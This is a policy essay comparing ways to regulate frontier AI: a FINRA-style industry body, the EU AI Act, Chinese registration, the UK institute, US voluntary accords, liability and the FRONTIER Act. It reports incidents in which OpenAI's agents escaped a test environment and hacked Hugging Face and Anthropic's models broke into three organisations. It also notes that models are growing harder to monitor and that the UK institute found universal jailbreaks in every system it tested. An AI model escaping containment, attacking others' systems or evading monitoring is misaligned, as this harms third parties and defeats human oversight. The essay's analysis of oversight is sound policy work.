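The House Transportation Committee published the fullest congressional account in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but Boeing did not report it to the agency. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA staff did not know. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA reported undue pressure. Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus was already selling a more fuel-efficient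 rival.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It had the power to ground the plane but let airlines keep flying it while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash happened before the new version was ready.

Official inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. The House committee thought delegation had badly weakened the FAA's oversight. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department called the system effective and doubted that more direct FAA involvement would necessarily have changed the result. An international panel of aviation regulators found that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. That seems the most useful finding, because an agency that doesn't understand a system can't tell which parts of the work are safe to delegate.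 Congress kept delegation, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work and barred managers from interfering with them.

### Conditions for success

| | Brokers | Nuclear operators | Boeing's certification unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do firms suffer from one another's accidents? | A little | Heavily, through liability, insurance and public opinion | No, a rival may gain orders |
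| Can a public authority step in? | Yes, the SEC can change rules and hear appeals | Yes, the NRC can close a plant | Yes, but the FAA knew too little and waited too long |
| Does the body see everything it must judge? | No, it covers brokers but not advisers | Mostly, since inspectors visit the whole plant | Yes, but staff did not pass on what they knew |

Nuclear power comes closest to meeting all three conditions, and its industry body has the best record. But the comparison covers only three cases, and nuclear plants differ from brokers in ways unrelated to regulation. For example, the United States has fewer than a hundred reactors, and they change slowly.

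The utilities that founded INPO also mostly had local monopolies, so one in Georgia could describe its mistakes to one in Pennsylvania without losing customers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission urged oil companies to create something like INPO, but warned that companies competing for the same oilfields would be less willing to share information. The commission also wanted the new body to be independent of the industry's lobbyists, but the companies put the safety centre they set up in 2011 inside their trade association.

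### The proposals for AI

AI developers compete even harder than oil companies. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* (Thomas, April 2026) makes this competition its main argument for a shared regulator. Like a bank that holds extra cash, a developer that spends longer on safety tests falls behind its rivals, and it may also lose the investors who would have funded its next model.

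In June, President Trump signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to National Law Review's *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested at about the same time that the government should supervise AI as the FAA supervises aviation. By July, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

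In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July), Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from open-source AI. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or evaded its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

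Three days later, Bloomberg's Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan. The reported plan did not settle who would pay for the regulator, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do. The 30-day review sometimes attributed to the plan comes from Hassabis and the June order.

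### Would AI developers be hostages of each other?

An AI accident can hurt the whole industry. Federal pressure grew after several break-ins by AI agents, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several companies together, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But developers can gain from a rival's trouble. In June the government used export controls against Anthropic, which temporarily disabled two of its models, and some of its customers could have switched to another company.

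Thomas expects rivalry to help enforcement, because a developer that can follow a rule cheaply will want the regulator to enforce it against competitors that find it expensive. This is plausible for rules where everyone can check compliance. But rivalry gives developers no reason to report their own near misses, and near-miss reports were the most valuable information nuclear operators shared. Congress could make developers more dependent on each other by copying the nuclear liability pool, requiring every frontier developer to contribute after a very costly accident at any one of them.

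Government backing is even weaker. The June order is voluntary, so a developer that disliked a review's result could release its model anyway unless the government found another power to stop it. Thomas wants a statute that makes membership compulsory, gives the rules legal force and exempts safety cooperation from antitrust law. He suggests that, until Congress passes one, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act and make compliance a condition of federal contracts.

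The SEC would be an odd choice of supervisor. It has experience overseeing self-regulatory organisations, but it has no experts on biological weapons, and in July OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private companies. Thomas would instead build a supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that already tests frontier models. Presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so he relies on the industry body's board for political independence. Public governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a new public governor would need majority support from both groups.

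Hassabis's plan leaves a large gap in oversight, because a review shortly before release does nothing about harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. FINRA had a similar gap with Madoff, whose fraud was in the half of his business that it did not oversee. Thomas would require models to pass safety tests before a developer used them internally, and would let auditors examine the choice of data, the training and the monitoring after release.

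In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) also call for access to internal systems. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. They point out that evaluators now get access one release at a time, at the company's discretion and under a non-disclosure agreement. They would have each developer commit to several years of funding and access in a single agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. They also expect the body to become a target for foreign spies, and advise it to decide before testing begins which results it will publish, which it will share only with the developer and which it will classify.

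The proposal's advice on testing is particularly sensible. Benchmarks soon become too easy, and a developer can change a model after it has passed. The body should therefore certify how a developer tests and monitors its models over time, and admit that its early judgements are provisional.

### Money, speed and the Constitution

Nguyen and colleagues liken industry funding to the fees that banks paid for credit ratings before 2008. They want neutral sources to pay for the standards, public-interest institutions to run the evaluations, and the industry to fund only shared testing tools. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would make the body less dependent on any single developer.

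But a developer that had to pay a fixed levy to a single body could not threaten to switch to a more lenient one, as banks could with rating agencies. Industry funding therefore looks less dangerous than industry control over the budget or the choice of evaluator. The SEC's experience with the NASD suggests that the body's board also needs close oversight.

The Cato Institute prefers several specialised bodies, each under an existing agency. The agency responsible for cybersecurity could supervise one and the health department another. This would put each body under officials who know its subject, and competition might produce better tests. Cato recognises that developers would look for the most lenient evaluator and proposes a common federal minimum to limit this. But one model can be good at both hacking and biology, and an attacker could use the two together. Separate bodies could miss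 that combined risk, much as several financial regulators each saw part of AIG before 2008 but none saw enough of it.

Cato's legal objection is harder to avoid. Congress can't give a private body unsupervised power to shut a company out of a market. In a case Alpine Securities brought against FINRA, a federal appeals court held at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC reviewed the decision. Close government control solves the constitutional problem but can bring back the delays that made self-regulation attractive.

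The main argument for these plans is speed. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports an AI version because federal rulemaking is slow, although the Examiner had published an argument for abolishing FINRA a year earlier. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested FINRA rule. Hassabis wants to update the tests about every three months, so under that procedure two newer versions could be due before the government had approved the first. Congress could avoid this by having the supervisor approve the broad standard and the method for changing tests, then letting technical staff replace individual tests without further approval. Decisions to block a model would still go to the supervisor, with a short deadline.

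### Steele's objection

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts that an industry body could do part of the work of regulating AI but objects to making it the whole system (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, which the Roosevelt Institute published on 23 September 2026). He worries that badly designed regulation could lock in an arrangement that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

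The 2008 crisis supports his main point. FINRA already existed, but it regulated brokerage firms and had no authority over AIG's swaps or the investment banks' parent companies, so even a perfect FINRA would not have addressed those risks. An AI body that tested models for dangerous capabilities would likewise do little about the risk that a model fails when thousands of companies depend on it.

Supporters can reply that they do not propose to replace the government. Hassabis asks for federal oversight, and Thomas would let the supervisor write a rule if the industry failed to produce an adequate one. Thomas also argues that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would at least bring this into a public process. His design guards better than Hassabis's against established companies influencing who has to comply. Hassabis would let the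 standards body, which has industry members, decide which models count as frontier models. Thomas would leave that decision to the government, starting with models whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that only a handful have reached.

Steele and the supporters therefore agree on more than his title suggests. They would disagree if Congress created the industry body and then treated the problem as solved. Strong public supervision of brokers' self-regulation took about forty years to develop. That is far too long for AI, so the law that creates the industry body needs to include the supervisor's powers.

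### What became of the plan

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that White House officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models, but the order stalled. Trump had little enthusiasm for new rules. The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* reports that he ruled Bessent out as his AI adviser on 25 September. Four days later, Trump and several technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

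In early October, Bessent sounded much less interested in a regulator. He said that AI executives who wanted limits should slow down on their own, and compared them to a serial killer asking someone to stop him, according to HotNews.ro's *Secretarul Trezoreriei SUA îi compară pe șefii din AI cu Hannibal Lecter*. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (7 October 2026), Nguyen still thought that self-regulation could work, but only with the government and others involved.

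By early December the government had not created a FINRA-style body, and officials were discussing how to carry out the accord. The companies had promised to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, and an oversight committee was due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, so it lacks the public power that made INPO's criticism effective at Peach Bottom.

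## Government regulators for frontier AI in the European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The accord that American AI companies signed in September 2026 depends on voluntary compliance. The European Union has instead given a public authority the power to inspect advanced AI models, fine their developers and keep models off the market. China requires developers to register chatbots and similar services before the public can use them. Britain has a government institute that tests frontier models but can't order a developer to do anything.

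### How the European Union classes a model

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its "high-risk" rules apply to particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which other companies can build into almost any product. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a very capable general-purpose model to a jet engine, which may be dangerous before anyone knows what it will power.

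A general-purpose model poses systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the law uses computation as a stand-in. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that its model is an exception.

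The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert. The criteria include the model's size and number of users. The Commission may struggle to defend a prediction of future harm, as American regulators did when they designated non-bank financial companies.

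All developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The risks include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Because these duties apply to each developer separately, they are closer to microprudential regulation than the term "systemic risk" suggests.

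The EU AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. A developer that signs the safety chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept. Before releasing each model, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. In most cases it must also bring in outside evaluators. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

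Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show the Commission by other means that it complies.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had already put much of Amodei's proposal into law.

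### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that in May 2026, while the Commission still lacked enforcement powers, OpenAI offered it access to a model with strong cybersecurity skills. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times, but they had not yet discussed access to its models.

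Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and order developers to reduce risks. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. Officials can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and access to the computers that run it. They can have as much access as the developer's employees, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the officials tested. If the danger is urgent and the developer appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Before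 the Commission fines a developer, the developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions within a month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is probably right, because his firm represents model developers, although Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of questions, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

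The first hard case came in the summer, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations during tests. Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews).

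In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In late November it was still gathering information and had not announced a fine or taken a model off the market.

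Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test once an agent reached another company's computers. The developers could answer that they never intended a real-world test. If they are right, the EU has the same gap as the standards body that Hassabis proposed. The Commission has a stronger case against the developer of any model that was already on sale in Europe when it broke out, since that developer had continuing duties to manage the model's risks.

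### Whether the AI Office can use its powers

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including just over 40, mostly with technical backgrounds, in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026) reports that at the end of July the Commission announced it would add 38 people to monitor AI companies. The office's initial budget in 2024 was about €46.5 million. The American bank stress test of 2009 used far more specialists than the safety unit has, even though bank loans are much better understood than frontier models.

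The Commission can hire outside experts for its evaluations, but must consider their recent contracts with developers before appointing them. It has also set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. Both measures help, but an open letter to EU leaders in November warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers report about themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the other signatories wanted the EU to be able to check claims about training computation and test results. The record of Bear Stearns, which calculated its own capital ratio, supports the case for such checks.

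The Commission's willingness to act may be a bigger problem than its staffing. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. All the leading frontier developers are American except for a few Chinese ones, so any large AI Act fine would probably provoke the same reaction. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger oversight, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years. Four months of questions is a reasonable start for a new authority, but SVB's supervisors also asked good questions, so it will be more useful to judge the Commission by how it responds to unsatisfactory answers.

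### What the Commission can change without a new law

The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and lawmakers added such rules during negotiations. The Commission's power to enforce them began three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, which is quick for European legislation but very slow compared with the pace of AI development.

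Later changes can be faster. The Commission can revise the computation threshold and the criteria for designation through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or national governments object within three months (they can extend this to six). It can also designate a single model, issue guidelines or approve a new version of the Code. But it cannot extend the Act to research the Act exempts. If the courts decide that the Act does not cover the summer's break-ins, only new legislation can bring such incidents under it.

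The threshold is already out of date, which shows how much this flexibility matters. Lawmakers chose it in 2023, when few models exceeded it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Even Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

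A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models. Suppose better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of skill to a third each year. A model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2026, less than 4% of the threshold. The rule therefore increasingly covers models that are no longer unusual, while missing efficient models with the skills that originally worried lawmakers.

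Raising the threshold would fix only the first problem, because the second requires criteria based on what a model can do. An internal Commission note from February listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 but put the criteria for systemic risk among the items it had "de-prioritised" (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although it has the power to do so and experts and national governments had asked it to.

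### The postponed high-risk rules

The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them, and the delay became law on 27 July 2026. Most of these rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the delay would allow time to finish the standards and guidelines that companies needed to comply (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). National governments had also been late in choosing the authorities that would enforce the rules (Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*). Both problems were real, but technology companies and the American government had also been pressing for weaker rules.

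Paech compares the delay to the hesitation of financial regulators before 2008. He objects particularly to the exemption for systems already in use before the new deadlines, because every delay increases the number of exempt systems. By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive, but she thinks the delay only gives the Commission more time, since rules that are too heavy now will be just as heavy in 2027.

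The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed. They were easier to prepare because one central office enforces them and independent experts drafted the Code in about ten months, with comments from companies and campaigners. The high-risk rules had to wait for technical standards and for 27 governments. Central enforcement and an adaptable code therefore seem better suited to a fast-moving technology, at least when there are only a few developers to watch.

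### China

Chinese regulators can write binding rules without a new law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, leads AI regulation and works with several ministries. Its main rules on generative AI date from 2023.

A company in China that wants to offer the public a chatbot or image generator able to influence public opinion must first assess the service's security and register with the regulator. It tests the model against a technical standard and applies through the regulator's provincial office, and officials may put their own questions to the model. Under a standard issued in February 2024, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of ordinary ones, so a developer couldn't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

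This is a licensing system that can keep a product off the market before any harm occurs, but much of it concerns what a model may say. The 2024 standard listed 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers. The list did not include the risk that a model might escape its developer's control. A chatbot that avoids every forbidden political topic could still be good at finding weaknesses in a power company's software.

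The rules on human-like services, in force since 15 July 2026, are more clearly about safety. They cover AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional bond with the user. The draft of December 2025 would have required providers to watch for emotional dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours and bring in a human when a user threatened suicide. The regulator went from this draft to enforceable rules in under seven months. Such measures are sensible protections against harm to individual users, but the rules were not designed to deal with cyberattacks or engineered diseases.

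China addresses catastrophic risk more in guidance than in binding rules. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but sets no detailed tests for frontier models. The 2023 rules also exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so a dangerous model kept in-house may escape the main controls, much as in Europe.

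The Chinese state also has informal power, and could presumably stop an AI release as quickly as it stopped Ant Group's share sale. But it let the peer-to-peer lending boom continue for years. Officials can only use their power against dangers they recognise, and a system built around checking models' answers may not train them to look for the right ones.

### The United Kingdom

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute assesses what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards work. It began as a taskforce with £100 million in government funding, more than twice the AI Office's initial budget, and has over 100 technical staff, including former researchers from leading AI companies.

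Developers give the institute access voluntarily, often before release. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that month, says its staff found "universal jailbreaks", methods that get a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests, for every system they tested. But finding one for biological misuse took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

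Developers can use such results to repair their safeguards, and few regulators could have produced them. However, the institute can't demand access to a model or make a developer fix a fault or delay a release. A company could stop cooperating when it had something to hide. The SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks had the same weakness.

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which set out its plans, but had not introduced a bill by September 2026. Existing regulators can apply their own laws to AI in areas such as medicine and finance, but none has general authority over frontier developers.

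There is a reasonable case for keeping the institute separate from enforcement, because engineers may speak more freely to researchers than to someone who can fine their employer, as nuclear operators did with INPO. But INPO worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could fine operators. Britain could give the institute a legal right to test models and still protect much of that openness by leaving penalties to a different authority.

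### Legal power and technical skill

| | European Union | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over frontier models | Can inspect models, fine developers and block sales | Can refuse registration or stop a public service | No special power |
| Main concern | Dangerous capabilities and loss of control | Content, with growing attention to users' safety | Dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards |
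| Technical capacity | Just over 40 staff in the safety unit in June 2026, plus outside experts | Officials run tests, but little is public about their expertise | More than 100 technical staff |
| Action so far | Formal requests for information, with no fine announced by late November 2026 | 302 services registered by the end of 2024 | More than 30 models tested by December 2025 |

The three records are hard to compare because each authority counts something different. China counts registered chatbots, whether or not anyone examined them for hacking skills, and Britain counts tests, whether or not the developer fixed what the testers found. China has used its legal power most, Britain has the strongest public record of testing, and the EU has the best legal basis for dealing with catastrophic risk. The EU could probably improve fastest, because hiring evaluators takes less time than passing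 a law, although it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

### Do such rules protect incumbents or drive developers away?

Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over far more customers than small ones can. The EU's data protection law gives some evidence that this advantage matters. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% for EU users just after the law took effect in 2018. The supplier market became about 17% more concentrated, and Google's share grew relative to its rivals'. The effect faded later, but it shows that a rule aimed at powerful companies can briefly help them.

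The AI Act's toughest duties apply only to systemic-risk models, so for now they fall mainly on incumbents. Any company that can afford such a large training run can usually afford to test the result. But as computation gets cheaper, smaller developers will cross the threshold and face the same duties, which is another reason to update it. Small companies also have reasons to want enforcement. After the Hugging Face attack, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained that Europe had responded with silence.

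In China, an app that simply uses a registered model can go through a lighter local procedure. This saves small developers time and money, but it also encourages them to depend on large companies' models.

The second objection is that strict rules drive development elsewhere. Europe is far behind the United States and China in AI, but it was behind before the Act existed. A company that moves its laboratory to California must still follow the rules if it offers its models in the EU. Paech recommends making market access conditional in this way so that governments keep some influence over foreign firms.

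A developer can still keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld new Llama models that could process images, blaming Europe's unpredictable regulation, although its main dispute at the time was over data protection. Regulation is therefore more likely to delay products or keep them out of Europe than to drive laboratories away, and European businesses would suffer much of the harm. Regulated developers can become internationally competitive, as DeepSeek and other Chinese developers did under compulsory registration. But those developers had a huge home market that foreign rivals could barely enter, and Europe's developers have no such protection.

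## The United States in 2026: voluntary accords, emergency controls and licensed auditors

Both companies whose break-ins European officials are investigating are American. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, so the federal government has relied on emergency powers written for other purposes and on voluntary promises. Several states have passed their own laws, and a bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire government-licensed auditors.

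### The response to the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's August report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces events over the rest of that month.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible | 5 |
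| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted this publicly | 10 |
| 23 July | Members of the House introduced two bills on frontier AI | 12 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training | 38 |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House | 80 |

Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. Anthropic took even longer to disclose its own models' break-ins, announcing them on 30 July although the tests went back to April. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner about internet access. In OpenAI's case, a duty to report an incident within three days of discovery would have saved little time, since most of the delay came before the discovery, and closer monitoring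 of the tests would have helped more.

Federal agencies announced no order against OpenAI in those weeks. The Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating several developers before OpenAI's admission, according to Axios. Congress produced bills quickly because some were nearly ready. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a draft on 4 June and spent seven weeks revising it, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases. They introduced the revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, two days after OpenAI's admission.

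Eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the White House had only a voluntary agreement. After the 2010 flash crash, by contrast, the SEC had trading halts in place within five weeks because it already had authority over the exchanges.

### Export controls and the White House accord

A month before the attack, the Commerce Department had used export controls as an emergency tool, which led Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After officials and the company discussed how to restore access, the administration lifted the controls around the end of that month.

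Export law lets officials act quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts their decisions from the public comment that new rules normally require and from the usual way of challenging an agency in court. But the law exists to control what reaches foreign countries and foreign citizens. OpenAI's agents were running inside one American company when they attacked another, which involved no obvious export. Other developers also learn little from an order issued under this law, because officials do not have to publish the danger they found or explain what would satisfy them.

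Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the September accord. It calls for internal controls, outside audits and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. President Trump called it "morally binding", although it has no legal force. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that misled the public about keeping its promises.

An investment bank that left the SEC's voluntary programme gave up favourable capital treatment, whereas a developer that abandons the accord risks mainly its reputation and the goodwill of the White House. That goodwill is valuable to a company whose products the government can restrict overnight, but relying on it makes compliance depend on what the president wants at the time.

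### The case for competition and liability

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta are the best-known executives who see little need for new controls. On this view, competition and legal liability already make developers careful, because customers leave a company whose products cause harm, and victims sue it.

There is some evidence for the first part. In September, Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns without any industry-wide slowdown. Meta and Nvidia also signed a letter in July arguing that restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would concentrate power in a few developers. Nvidia noted that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to contain the attack. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, since limits on AI development would reduce Nvidia's chip sales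 and Meta releases open-weight models. But defenders are safer when they can choose among several tools than when they depend on a single supplier.

Liability has advantages too. A court can apply ordinary negligence law to a new product without waiting for a statute, and the developer, which knows the product best, decides how to make it safer. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would strengthen liability by letting victims sue over hacking by AI agents. The bills would suit an attack like the one on Hugging Face, with an identifiable victim, a measurable loss and a defendant that can pay.

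Liability works much less well for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion and its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. It would reject a $500 million safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent expected harm worth four times its cost. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could pay $2 trillion, and money can't compensate people who have died.

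Law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a partial remedy. When a small accident reveals that a developer was also running a much larger risk, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the harm that could have happened. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had not happened, and experts disagree about such estimates by factors of a hundred or more.

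### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a way to combine private competition with public goals. The government would set the required outcomes and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators, and the government would check the regulators' results and could withdraw their licences.

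With self-driving cars, for example, the government might set a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles. One private regulator could inspect the software, while another could collect data from the cars every night. If the second method prevented as many crashes at half the cost, manufacturers would switch to it. The government would not need to know in advance which method was better. Private regulators could also pay enough to attract good engineers.

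This depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. Catastrophes, unlike crashes, are too rare to count. A careless regulator that leaves its client with a 1% chance of disaster each year still has about a 90% chance of a perfect record after ten years, and with that record it looks the same as a careful competitor. Developers then have a strong incentive to choose whichever regulator is cheaper and less demanding.

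How the government pays private regulators also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled such a market in *Both Eyes Open* and found that rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire. Developers learn how hard their regulator looks and behave just well enough to avoid detection, which leaves the regulator with little to gain from better methods. In their model, it works better to pay regulators routinely and withhold the money if they miss something they should have found, although the government then needs a way to discover what they missed.

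### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925, applies this approach to catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve a model that helps with certain weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evades control.

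A company's duties depend on its size, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and have an outsider audit compliance every year |
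| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

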